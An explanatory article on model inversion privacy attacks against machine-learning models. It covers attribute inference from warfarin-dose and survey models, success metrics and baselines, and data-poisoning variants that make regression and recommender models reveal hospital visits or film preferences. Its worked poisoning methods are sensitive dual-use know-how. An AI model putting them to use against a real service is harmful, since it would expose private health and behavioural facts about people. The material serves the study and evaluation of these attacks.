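# Model inversion attacks and non-sensitive attributes

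## What is model inversion, and what makes an attribute non-sensitive?

Model inversion is a family of privacy attacks on machine learning. A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past examples, and people normally use it to make a prediction from facts about a case. An attacker inverts the model by using its predictions or inner workings to learn facts about the people the data describes. The term comes from Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, who in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014) guessed patients' genetic markers using a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

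The attacker started with ordinary facts about the patient, such as age, height and weight. Papers on model inversion usually call such facts non-sensitive attributes and assume the attacker already knows them. But an attacker may not know them, or may be trying to learn them. So it matters what "non-sensitive" means and who decides.

### Records, labels and confidence scores

Imagine a hospital that trains a model to predict which patients will need readmission within a year. The training data are ten invented patients.

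| Patient | Age group | Sex | Postcode | Marital status | Diagnosis | Predicted outcome | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–44 | F | 4401 | married | none | not readmitted | 0.91 |
| 2 | 60+ | M | 4402 | widowed | diabetes | readmitted | 0.84 |
| 3 | 45–59 | F | 4401 | married | none | not readmitted | 0.77 |
| 4 | 18–29 | M | 4403 | single | none | not readmitted | 0.95 |
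| 5 | 60+ | F | 4402 | married | none | readmitted | 0.58 |
| 6 | 45–59 | M | 4403 | divorced | diabetes | readmitted | 0.73 |
| 7 | 30–44 | M | 4402 | married | none | not readmitted | 0.88 |
| 8 | 18–29 | F | 4401 | single | none | not readmitted | 0.93 |
| 9 | 60+ | M | 4401 | married | none | readmitted | 0.61 |
| 10 | 45–59 | F | 4403 | married | none | not readmitted | 0.80 |

Each patient's row is a record, and each column from age group to diagnosis is an attribute (machine-learning papers also say "feature"). The trained model takes those five values and returns a predicted label, either "readmitted" or "not readmitted". Many models also return a confidence score, a number for how strongly the model predicts the label. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* that many classifiers, meaning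 models that choose from a fixed set of labels, get this score by computing a number for each label, and then pick the label with the highest number. The model's prediction is much stronger for patient 2, at 0.84, than for patient 5, at 0.58. For simplicity, suppose that all ten predictions came true, so that the outcome column also records what happened to each patient.

### What the attacker is after

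Attacks on a model, called the target model, differ in what the attacker tries to recover. In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a particular person's record and wants one or a few of the missing values, such as patient 6's diagnosis. In record reconstruction, the attacker wants patient 6's entire row. In class reconstruction, the attacker picks one of the model's labels and works out a typical input for it, without targeting a particular row. With the hospital model, this would produce a composite readmitted patient, which is not much of a privacy breach. But a face-recognition model has one label per person, so a typical input for a label is a picture of that person's face. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered recognisable pictures starting from a name and access to the model.

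The less an attacker knows about a record at the start, the closer attribute inference comes to record reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) treats attribute inference as a special case of reconstruction in which the attacker already knows part of the record. Success is judged differently in class reconstruction. As Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, an inferred attribute is either right or wrong for that individual, whereas researchers typically judge a reconstructed face by asking people how much it looks like the real one.

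Researchers don't agree on what "model inversion" means. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (2019) uses it as a synonym for "attribute inference". *Robust Privacy* (2026) separates the two and reserves "model inversion" for reconstructing representative samples. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term similarly in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found no agreed definition of data reconstruction either. The broad sense of "model inversion", which covers attribute inference, reconstruction of representative samples and data reconstruction, best suits the study of non-sensitive attributes because they appear in all three.

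Attacks also differ in whose data they expose. The target is usually someone in the training set, but *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) separates out attacks that recover the input someone has just submitted to the model. These can work even if the model never memorised that person's record. In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022), Salem, Cherubin and colleagues discuss another variant, where the target is anyone from the population that the training data came from. They consider it debatable whether success there is a privacy risk, since the attacker may be learning about people whose data the model's owner never held.

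Two other attacks are closely related to model inversion. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know only whether patient 6's record was in the training data. In property inference, the attacker wants to learn something about the dataset as a whole, such as what share of the hospital's patients have diabetes.

### What the attacker can see

With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries to the target model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, usually because the model can be downloaded. A developer who ships a model inside a phone app has given white-box access to anyone determined enough to extract it. This access can reveal more than the owner expects. For example, BigML, an online service that hosts models, published decision trees (models built as a branching series of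 questions) along with the number of training records that had followed each path. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used those counts in an attack.

A label-only attack is a black-box attack that uses the predicted label but no confidence scores, as if the hospital had deleted the last column of the table. The line between black-box and white-box access varies, and *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* mentions earlier work that counts confidence scores as white-box information.

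### Who decides that an attribute is sensitive

A sensitive attribute is one that the law, the data holder or an experimenter has marked as needing protection. Every other attribute in the record is non-sensitive. The definition depends on this marking because there is no agreement on which attributes should be marked.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits processing certain kinds of data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, genetics, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, politics, religion and union membership. Age and marital status are not on the list, so they are personal data without this extra protection. The Philippine Data Privacy Act classes both as "sensitive personal information", along with education, as the National Privacy Commission's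 *DPA of 2012* (2012) shows. The hospital's table therefore has three sensitive columns under Philippine law but only one under the GDPR.

Legal lists of sensitive attributes can also change. A bill in the Senate of the Philippines (2023) would remove marital status and age from the country's list. A change to the EU's definition of special category data was under discussion in 2025, but the European Commission left it out of its final proposal, according to *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025).

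Beyond what the law requires, whoever holds the data decides which attributes to treat as sensitive, and in research, whoever designs the experiment does. Mehnaz and colleagues describe a sensitive attribute as one that the person does not want to reveal to the public. They had to pick the columns themselves, and chose marital status in a census dataset, and age group and alcohol consumption in a survey about how people like their steak. In the warfarin study, by contrast, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues included race, which the GDPR would protect, in the "basic demographics" they allowed their attacker to know.

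None of this makes any difference to the attack algorithm. Write the target model as $f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$, where the $x$'s are the attributes of a record, and write $y$ for the outcome the attacker knows. The basic attack fills in the known attributes, tries every possible value $v$ for the unknown one, and keeps the best:

$$\hat{x}_1 = \arg\max_{v}\; \text{fit}\big(y,\, f(v, x_2, \dots, x_d)\big)\cdot p(v)$$

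The fit term is high when the model's output agrees with the known outcome. The prior $p(v)$ is how common the value is before anyone queries the model. Papers tend to call $x_1$ the sensitive attribute, but that is only a numbering convention. In their original algorithm, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues refer to known attributes and a "target attribute", which is a good neutral name for whatever the attacker wants to learn.

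Suppose the attacker knows that patient 6 was readmitted to hospital, and knows everything else about him except his diagnosis. The attacker needs only two queries, one with "diabetes" filled in and one with "none". The model predicts readmission for "diabetes" but, say, not for "none". Leaving the prior aside, diabetes therefore fits the known readmission better. Now suppose the attacker is a colleague who knows about the diabetes and is curious whether the man is married. The colleague runs the same program on the marital status column, with one query for each of the four statuses.

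The attack does depend on how many values the column can take, since the program has to try them all, and on how much the prediction changes when the value changes. If the hospital's model barely uses marital status, then whether in Dublin or Manila, its predictions will reveal little about who is married.

### Known, missing or wanted

Some non-sensitive attributes are quasi-identifiers, which do not identify a person alone but may do so in combination. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) gives gender, job, postcode and age as examples. In the hospital's table, at least two patients share each age group, sex and postcode, but each of the ten patients has a unique combination of the three. This makes re-identification possible, meaning that an attacker could link a nameless record to a named person.

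A non-sensitive attribute can play any of three roles in an attack, and the same column can change roles from one attack to the next:

- Known to the attacker: someone who knows patient 6's age group, sex, postcode and marital status uses them to infer his diagnosis.
- Missing: someone wants the same diagnosis but has no idea of his postcode or marital status.
- Wanted: someone who knows his diagnosis uses the model to find out whether he is married, or how old he is.

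Most of the literature deals with which attributes the attacker knows. According to *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), most current model inversion attacks assume, among other things, that the attacker knows all the non-sensitive attributes. Other papers drop this assumption, including *Model Inversion Attacks for Online Prediction Systems: Without Knowledge of Non-Sensitive Attributes* (Hidano, Murakami and colleagues, 2018).

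Fewer studies directly examine non-sensitive attributes as the target of an attack, partly because of how researchers define the problem. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes model inversion as the recovery of sensitive information. Under a definition like that, a researcher who wants to test whether a model reveals marital status begins by declaring marital status sensitive, as Mehnaz and colleagues did. Much of the evidence about ordinary facts is therefore in papers that describe those facts as sensitive.

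### How to tell whether an attack worked

Suppose an attacker wants to know which of the ten patients have diabetes. After some queries, the attacker notices that diabetes pushes the model towards predicting readmission, and adopts a crude rule of guessing "diabetes" for everyone who was readmitted and "none" for everyone else. The rule flags patients 2, 5, 6 and 9, but only 2 and 6 have diabetes. The other six guesses are correct.

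Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right, here eight out of ten, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here two out of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the attacker flags, here two out of two, or 100%.

An accuracy of 80% here is no better than the majority-guess baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value without querying the model. Eight of the ten patients have no diagnosis, so guessing "none" every time is 80% accurate, but its recall is zero because it misses both patients with a diagnosis. Its precision is undefined because it flags no one, though papers usually report it as zero.

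The same thing happens with real data. Mehnaz and colleagues tested attacks on a model trained on the US General Social Survey. In the training data, 19.8% of respondents said they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Guessing "no" for everyone was 80.2% accurate, which was better than any of the actual attacks, but it identified none of the viewers. An attacker can inflate recall just as easily by guessing "diabetes" for all ten patients, which gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

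One remedy is to report the gain over a baseline. Salem and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as

$$\text{Adv} = \frac{\Pr[\text{correct}] - G}{1 - G}$$

where $G$ is the success rate of someone with the same prior knowledge and no model. Zero means no gain and one means a perfect attack. With the majority guess as $G$, the crude rule's advantage is (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), which is zero, even though it found both diabetic patients. The formula is only as informative as the kind of success that goes into it, and plain accuracy treats a missed diabetic and a false alarm as equally bad. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore add the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both kinds of right answer and both kinds of error into account and runs from −1 to 1. The majority guess scores 0 on it and the crude rule about 0.61.

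Even that 0.61 does not prove a leak, because any doctor could have said, without querying the hospital's model, that diabetic patients tend to come back.

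## How did the first attacks use non-sensitive attributes?

The doctor's objection is especially strong for warfarin, because the right dose depends partly on the patient's genes. Some patients need ten times as much as others. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, so doctors start with a standard dose and adjust it over several weeks until the patient's blood clots at the right speed. This final dose is called the stable dose.

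Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose a patient needs. Everyone has two copies of each, and the VKORC1 marker comes in a G and an A version, so a patient is G/G, A/G or A/A. In *The Genetic Polymorphisms of CYP2C9 and VKORC1 in the Saudi Population* (2025), G/G patients needed about 6 mg a day more than A/A patients. VKORC1 explains about 27% of the variation in stable dose, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. A patient's dose is therefore a clue to the patient's genes.

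### Guessing a gene from a dose

Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear regression, which multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds up the results, on the records of 2,644 warfarin patients. The records were already public in de-identified form, so the researchers could check every guess. Their attacker wanted to know a patient's VKORC1 or CYP2C9 variant and started with:

- black-box access to the model
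- the patient's stable dose
- the prior for every attribute, and the typical size of the model's errors, which medical papers often publish
- some or all of the patient's other attributes

The last item came in two versions. One attacker knew only "basic demographics", meaning age band, race, height and weight. The other also knew the patient's medications, other illnesses, smoking status and everything else in the record except the genes.

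The attack has four steps:

1. List every complete record that agrees with what the attacker knows.
2. Run each of these candidate records through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give each candidate a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose is close to the real one and if the values in the record are common.
4. For each genetic variant, add up the weights of the candidates that contain it, and choose the variant with the largest total.

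In symbols, the attacker's guess for the target attribute $x_t$ is

$$\hat{x}_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{x' :\, x'_t = v,\; x'_K = x_K} \pi\big(y, f(x')\big) \prod_i p_i(x'_i)$$

where $x_K$ stands for the attributes the attacker knows, $y$ is the real dose, $\pi(y, f(x'))$ is the chance of that dose when the model predicts $f(x')$, and $p_i$ is the prior for attribute $i$. The sum is what lets the attack cope with missing attributes. In the slides for their talk, Fredrikson and colleagues show three candidates for a white patient in their fifties on a dose of 42. The candidates differ in their genes, but also in whether the patient has a history of cancer, heart disease or diabetes. The attacker doesn't know the medical history and doesn't need to settle it, because step 4 adds up over all the possibilities.

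Multiplying the priors treats the attributes as unrelated. If a marker is more common in one ethnic group than in another, the formula doesn't account for that, even when the attacker knows the patient's race. Fredrikson and colleagues prove that the method makes the fewest errors possible for someone who knows only the separate priors, but they note that it may do badly when those priors contain little information about how the attributes are correlated.

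For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant was right 36% of the time, and the attack was right 58% of the time. On the advantage scale, that is (0.58 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.34. The researchers also trained a model on the original data specifically to predict the gene, to estimate the best accuracy an attacker could achieve, and it was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the same attack on the same model nor a model trained specifically to predict the gene was any more accurate.

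The attack also worked on 853 patients outside the training data, predicting VKORC1 only 3 points less accurately than for patients in it. This small but consistent gap suggests that the model leaked information about the training patients in particular. But most of the 22-point gain seems to come from the general relationship between genes and dose, which the model was built to capture.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the dose. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* notes that this is somewhat unrealistic, because the dose is itself sensitive and correlated with the genes. The 36% baseline doesn't use the dose, so the comparison attributes to the model whatever a pharmacologist could have worked out from the dose alone.

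### From doses to survey answers

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues moved from linear regression on medical data to decision trees on survey data. A tree returns a label instead of a number, so the attacker can no longer measure how far a predicted dose is from the real one. The attacker instead uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each label for cases with a given true label. BigML displayed these tables, along with the priors, even for models offered only as black boxes.

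When the attacker knows every attribute except the target, the rule shrinks to the basic attack, fit times prior, with the confusion matrix supplying the fit. Mehnaz and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$C[y, y'] \cdot p(v), \qquad C[y, y'] = \Pr[f(x) = y' \mid y \text{ is the true label}]$$

where $y'$ is the label the model predicts when the attacker enters $v$. The priors of the known attributes drop out because they are the same for every candidate.

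Take patient 6 again, the diabetic man who was readmitted to hospital. Suppose the hospital retrains its model on many more patients and adds a third label, "transferred". As before, 20% of patients have diabetes, but the new model makes mistakes. Among patients who were readmitted, it predicts "readmitted" for 70%, "not readmitted" for 25% and "transferred" for 5%. The attacker knows everything about patient 6 except his diagnosis, and makes two queries.

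| Diabetes entered as | Predicted label | Chance of that prediction for a readmitted patient | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | readmitted | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| no | not readmitted | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The model predicts the true label only when the attacker enters "yes". But "no" has the larger product, so the attacker wrongly concludes that patient 6 doesn't have diabetes.

The result is "no" because the priors favour "no" by 4 to 1, while the two predictions favour "yes" by only 2.8 to 1 (0.70 to 0.25). With these error rates, the same predictions would produce a "yes" only if diabetes affected more than about 26% of patients. A more accurate model would also change the result. With 0.90 and 0.05 in the matrix, the products would be 0.18 for "yes" and 0.04 for "no".

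The attacker also learns more than the final guess shows. If 0.14 and 0.20 are treated as relative weights, patient 6 has a 41% chance of having diabetes, up from 20% before the queries. An insurer might care about that increase even though the attack's final guess is "no".

The 2015 rule also reverses a probability. Its confusion matrix gives the chance of the prediction given the true outcome, whereas the 2014 attack used the chance of the true outcome given the prediction. Dividing each product by how often the model predicts that label overall converts the first into the second. If the hospital's model predicts "readmitted" for 25% of all patients and "not readmitted" for 70%, the scores become 0.56 for "yes" and about 0.29 for "no", and the attack gets patient 6 right. Without this division, the 2015 rule favours values that lead the model to predict a common label, as well as values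 that are common themselves.

### Cheaters and film viewers

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the rule on two trees that other people had published on BigML. One was trained on a survey about steak, commissioned by the news site FiveThirtyEight, that also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. The researchers used the 332 respondents who had answered both that question and the one about steak. The other tree was trained on the General Social Survey, with 16,127 usable respondents, and the target was whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

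Another attack was white-box and used BigML's path counts. What the attacker already knows about a person rules out most paths through the tree. The counts show how many training respondents took each of the remaining paths, and so which combinations of answers occurred in the data. The confusion matrix can't show this because it describes the model's errors over the whole dataset.

| Guesser | Steak: accuracy | Steak: precision | Steak: recall | Film: accuracy | Film: precision | Film: recall |
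|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4% | 100% | 21.1% | 80.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Black-box rule | 85.8% | 85.7% | 21.1% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Always "no" | 82.9% | 0% | 0% | 82.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tree trained to predict the target | 99.8% | 100% | 98.6% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 2.3% |

The steak data included 57 people who admitted cheating. The black-box rule labeled 14 people as cheaters, 12 of them correctly. The white-box attack labeled 12, all correctly. This is a serious breach for those 12 people, even though the attack missed the other 45 and was less than four percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority answer.

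The film results are much weaker. The white-box attack had perfect precision, but it identified only about 22 of some 3,200 viewers. More than 60% of the black-box rule's "yes" guesses were wrong. The table lists 82.0% accuracy for always guessing "no", which looks like a misprint, since its other figures imply about 80.2%. Even compared with 80.2%, the white-box attack improved accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Fredrikson and colleagues attribute the low recall to the prior, since about 80% of people in both surveys answered "no". But the tree trained directly on the film question identified only 2.3% of viewers, so the other survey answers were evidently little help in predicting who watched these films.

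Being in the training data mattered far more here than it had for warfarin. When the researchers trained new trees on half of each dataset, the attacks did better on people in that half than on everyone else, by up to 70% in precision and 20% in recall. A likely reason is that a tree can keep splitting its data until only a few people share a path, whereas a linear regression has to fit everyone with one set of weights.

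### When can an attribute leak?

These experiments showed that some attributes leak and others don't, but gave no general way to tell which. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues approached the question in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (2016) with a pair of games, a technique borrowed from cryptography. In both games, the player gets some facts about a record drawn from the training data and has to guess the target attribute, but only in the first can the player query the model. The leak is the difference between the success rates in the two games.

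The result depends on which facts each player gets. In Wu and colleagues' formulation of the warfarin attack, only the player with the model gets the patient's stable dose, so the difference between the players' results measures the combined value of the model and the dose. The framework also allows both players to get the dose, which would isolate what the model adds.

Wu and colleagues then solved a simple case exactly. Every attribute has two equally common values, the attributes are independent, and the model has two possible outputs. The attacker knows the output and every attribute except one. The answer depends on that attribute's influence, which is the share of all possible records for which changing that attribute alone changes the output. The attacker queries both values. If the outputs differ, only one can match the known output, and the attacker is certain. If they are the same,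 the attacker has to guess. The success rate is

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{Inf}_i(f)}{2}$$

and no other method can do better. If switching "married" to "single" changes the prediction for 10% of possible records, the attacker gets marital status right 55% of the time instead of 50%. The formula has no term for how the model was trained, because in this setting only the finished function matters.

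If a model's output depends on whether the number of "yes" answers in a record is odd or even, changing any one answer always changes the output. Every attribute therefore has an influence of 1, the maximum, and the attacker always succeeds. The opposite extreme is a model that gives the same output for every record except one. With ten attributes, each has an influence of 1/512, and the attacker does little better than guessing at random.

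Wu and colleagues then let the attacker be wrong about some of the known attributes. If the odd-or-even model has ten attributes and the attacker knows nine, each with a 95% chance of being right, the success rate of the same method drops from 100% to about 69%. The model was easy to invert because it is sensitive to every attribute, but that sensitivity also means a single wrong attribute flips the attacker's answer. Wu and colleagues call this "invertibility interference". This example is a worst case; in a linear model like the warfarin one, a slightly wrong age shifts the predicted dose only slightly. The exact formula also leaves out skewed priors, which decided the result for patient 6. But the example shows that the non-sensitive attributes can matter as much to an attack as the model does.

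### The attacker who already knows everything else

The 2014 and 2015 attacks did not always require the attacker to know every other attribute. The warfarin attacker with basic demographics didn't know the patient's medications, and the black-box attack on the steak survey handled two unknown yes-or-no attributes by making four queries. Mehnaz and colleagues are therefore slightly unfair when they describe these attacks as assuming full knowledge of the other attributes. But the number of combinations grows quickly as more attributes are unknown. An attacker who knows only patient 6's age group and sex has to try three postcodes, four marital statuses and two diagnoses, which makes 24 candidate records. Twenty unknown yes-or-no attributes would make more than a million. Trying every combination is impossible in practice for a photograph, where every pixel is unknown, and the 2015 paper used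 a different method to reconstruct faces.

The short product rule avoids this problem by requiring the attacker to know every non-sensitive attribute. *Robust Privacy* defends this assumption on the grounds that outsiders can commonly observe, obtain or reasonably guess such attributes. That is plausible for age and sex, but much less so for a warfarin patient's full list of medications and other illnesses, which few people besides a doctor, an insurer or a close relative would know. Hidano and colleagues asked what an attacker could do without knowing any non-sensitive attributes.

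## Can an attack succeed without knowing the non-sensitive attributes?

An attack can succeed without knowledge of the non-sensitive attributes if the attacker can change the model first. Many services regularly retrain their models, and some of the new training data comes from ordinary users, so an attacker can add invented records to change what the model learns. Researchers had mostly studied this technique, called data poisoning, as a way to make a model less accurate, but Hidano and colleagues used it to make a model easier to invert.

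### Side knowledge as a variable

Hidano and colleagues published their attack in 2017 and extended it in 2018. Some model inversion attacks need all of a person's non-sensitive attributes, which an attacker often can't find out, so it was unclear how dangerous those attacks were in practice.

Hidano and colleagues' general model inversion framework lets the attacker's side knowledge vary. In the notation of the warfarin attack, the attacker knows the attributes $x_K$, where $K$ can range from every attribute except the target to none. Fredrikson and colleagues' attack with full knowledge is the special case at one end of this range. At the other end, the attacker sees the model's output for a person but knows none of that person's other attributes.

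The attack for that case has two stages:

1. The attacker adds crafted records to the training data, so that the next retraining turns the current model into one that the attacker has chosen.
2. The attacker observes the new model's output for a particular person and works out the target attribute from it.

Hidano and colleagues call the chosen model the "target model". Since that term already means the model under attack, "goal model" is less confusing. They define it as a model that an attacker can invert without the non-sensitive attributes. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) describes the idea as changing the model into one "that the adversary knows how to invert".

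This attack makes the non-sensitive attributes unnecessary by poisoning the model so that its output depends on them as little as possible. It does not recover these attributes, and a successfully poisoned model reveals less about them than the original did.

### A regression with two attributes switched off

Hidano and colleagues worked out the method for linear regression. An invented example shows why it works. Suppose a model computes

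$$y = 2 + 3a + b + 0.5c$$

where $a$ is a yes-or-no attribute that the attacker wants, $b$ is a whole number from 0 to 4, and $c$ is a whole number from 0 to 2. The attacker sees that the model's output for someone is 7. That fits a person with $a=1$, $b=2$ and $c=0$, but it also fits a person with $a=0$, $b=4$ and $c=2$. The only other combination that gives 7 is $a=1$, $b=1$ and $c=2$. If all combinations are equally common, the odds are 2 to 1 that $a$ is 1, and an attacker who doesn't know $b$ or $c$ can't do any better.

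Now suppose the attacker poisons the training data until the weights of $b$ and $c$, known as their coefficients, both fall to 0.05.

| Person | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output before poisoning | Output after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 5.1 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2.3 |

Before poisoning, $b$ and $c$ together could raise the output by as much as 5, which was enough to hide the 3 points that come from $a$. After poisoning, they can raise it by at most 0.3. Everyone with $a=0$ now gets an output between 2 and 2.3, and everyone with $a=1$ gets one between 5 and 5.3, so an attacker can infer $a$ from the output alone.

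*GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) also describes the attack as poisoning that sets the coefficients of the non-sensitive attributes to zero. In practice, retraining would probably also change the constant 2 and the coefficient of $a$. An attacker who can query the model can measure both, because four well-chosen queries are enough to determine the constant and all the coefficients of a linear model with three attributes.

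This approach also avoids the problem of wrong side knowledge, since the attacker uses no facts about the person. In Wu and colleagues' odd-or-even example, an attacker with slightly unreliable facts did far worse than one with perfect facts. The method does not depend on $a$ being the sensitive attribute. An attacker who wanted $b$ would switch off $a$ and $c$ instead.

### How fake records change a coefficient

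Linear regression usually chooses its coefficients by least squares, which makes the squared errors as small as possible. When $b$ is unrelated to the other attributes, its coefficient is

$$\frac{\sum (b - \bar{b})(y - \bar{y})}{\sum (b - \bar{b})^2}$$

where $\bar{b}$ and $\bar{y}$ are averages. Take another invented dataset, with 100 real records. In each of them $b$ is one unit above or below average, and its coefficient is 1, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both 100. The attacker adds ten fake records with an average outcome. Five have $b$ ten units above average and five have it ten units below. The fakes add nothing to the top and 1,000 to the bottom, so the coefficient drops to 100/1,100, or about 0.09.

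If the fakes had $b$ only one unit from average, like the real records, ten of them would only reduce the coefficient to 100/110, or about 0.91, and it would take 1,000 to bring it down to 0.09. This crude version of the attack therefore needs many more fakes if the service rejects implausible values. An attacker can shrink the coefficient faster by giving the fakes outcomes that run against the real trend. As *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) points out, the outcome in a regression is a number that the attacker is free to set.

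*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) studies how best to change chosen coefficients, for example by shrinking a large one so that its attribute seems irrelevant. But the attacker in that study can read the whole dataset, which makes model inversion unnecessary. A privacy attacker therefore has to work with less information.

The attack on linear regression also makes the model less accurate if $b$ and $c$ affect the outcome, because the poisoned model ignores them. People who rely on the model may notice its bad predictions. With a warfarin model, the attacker would also be endangering patients.

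The attacker also has to see the model's output for the target person after the retraining. In the original warfarin attack, knowing the patient's stable dose was enough. Poisoning doesn't change the dose a patient needs, so the attacker can't use the stable dose in place of the poisoned model's output. However, the target person doesn't have to be in the training data, because the attack exposes whatever record the model has just processed.

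Hidano and colleagues found the attack effective on two real datasets. Mehnaz and colleagues note that it only applies to models that keep learning from data an attacker can poison. They offer an attack that needs no poisoning, for use when the attacker knows part of a record.

### Linking a hospital to a bus line

Recommender systems suit this kind of attack better, because anyone can open an account and rate items. In *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) attacked systems that use matrix factorisation. These systems start from a large table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is blank, and the system predicts the missing ratings.

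To do this, it gives every user and every item a list of numbers, 30 each in these experiments. It predicts a rating by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's corresponding number and adding the products. In matrix form, $\hat{M} = UV$, where $U$ holds the users' numbers and $V$, known as the item profile, holds the items' numbers. The system alternately adjusts $U$ and $V$, keeping the other fixed, until the predictions closely match the known ratings. It then recommends the items with the highest predictions among those the user hasn't rated.

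The attacker picks a sensitive item, such as a hospital, and a few harmless "decoy" items, such as a bus line. Fake users then submit ratings that make the system treat the decoys as similar to the hospital. At the next update, the system starts recommending the bus line to people who have been to the hospital.

Suppose each user and each item has two numbers. One user has visited the hospital and has the numbers (2, 0.5). Another has never been there and has (0.2, 1.5).

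| Item | Item's numbers | Prediction for hospital visitor | Prediction for other user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Bus line before poisoning | (0.05, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Bus line after poisoning | (0.38, 0.12) | 0.82 | 0.26 |

The system won't recommend the hospital to someone who has already been there. But after poisoning, the bus line has a high predicted rating for that person and a low one for the other user. If the hospital visitor mentions online that the app keeps suggesting a particular bus line, the attacker can guess that they have been to the hospital.

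The regression attack removes the connection between the output and the non-sensitive attributes. The recommender attack instead creates a connection between a harmless item, such as a bus line, and a sensitive one. Users have no reason to keep the harmless item secret, and hiding sensitive recommendations doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker looks only at the harmless ones.

### Choosing the fake ratings

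The attacker wants the item profile after poisoning, $V^*$, to make the following quantity small:

$$\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{d \in D} \lVert v_s - v^*_d \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{s \in S} \lVert v_s - v^*_s \rVert^2 \;+\; \mu \lVert V^* - V \rVert^2$$

$S$ is the set of sensitive items and $D$ the set of decoys. An item's numbers are $v$ before poisoning and $v^*$ afterwards. The first term is small when the decoys have moved to where the sensitive items used to be, and the second is small when the sensitive items have stayed in place. An objective that only made the two kinds of item similar after poisoning could be met by setting all their numbers to zero, and the system would then recommend the decoys to nobody.

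The last term is for disguise. It is smaller when poisoning changes the item profile less, which should make the fake users look more like real ones. The attacker can set $\mu$ to zero to ignore disguise, or raise it to make the attack stealthier but less accurate.

The attacker can change the item profile only by submitting ratings. A program therefore starts with some fake ratings, estimates how changing each one would move the item profile, adjusts them, and repeats. It also limits how many items each fake user rates. In the experiments, the limit was the real users' average of 15 venues or 62 films.

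Estimating the effect of a fake rating requires the real users' numbers, which the attacker doesn't have. Hidano and colleagues' first version of the attack assumed that the attacker had the full table of ratings, which would already contain the secrets the attacker wants. Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Practical Model Inversion Attacks for Recommender Systems* by filling in the users' numbers at random. The attacker then needs only the item profile, which describes items rather than people and which some systems may publish.

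### Finding hospital visitors and film fans

The 2020 experiments used Manhattan check-ins from the app Foursquare and film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each dataset, the researchers chose one sensitive item and picked decoys at random. The Foursquare decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. The attack flagged a user if the system recommended at least a certain number of decoys to them. The table shows the best results and the settings that produced them.

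| | Foursquare | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1,722 | 814 |
| Items | 1,983 places | 1,124 films |
| Sensitive item | a hospital | a film tagged "adultery" |
| Users to find | 18 visitors | 20 who gave it five stars |
| Fake users | 86 | 41 |
| Recommendations per user | 5 | 10 |
| Decoys | 3 | 5 |
| Decoys needed to flag a user | 3 | 5 |
| Precision | 100% | 74.6% |
| Recall | 50% | 23.5% |
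| Precision of a random guess | 1.05% | 2.46% |

On Foursquare, the attack found about nine of the 18 hospital visitors, on average over 20 runs, and flagged no one else. On MovieLens, it found between four and five of the 20 people, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false positives. Hidano and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall to an attacker with no particular target, because even a short list of names can do harm if the names are correct.

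A random guess is a very weak baseline. But the doctor's objection, that anyone could have made the same inference without the model, is less convincing here than it was for warfarin. Doctors know that genes affect the dose, but nobody would know that a recommendation for a randomly chosen bus line points to a hospital visit, because that link did not exist until the attacker created it.

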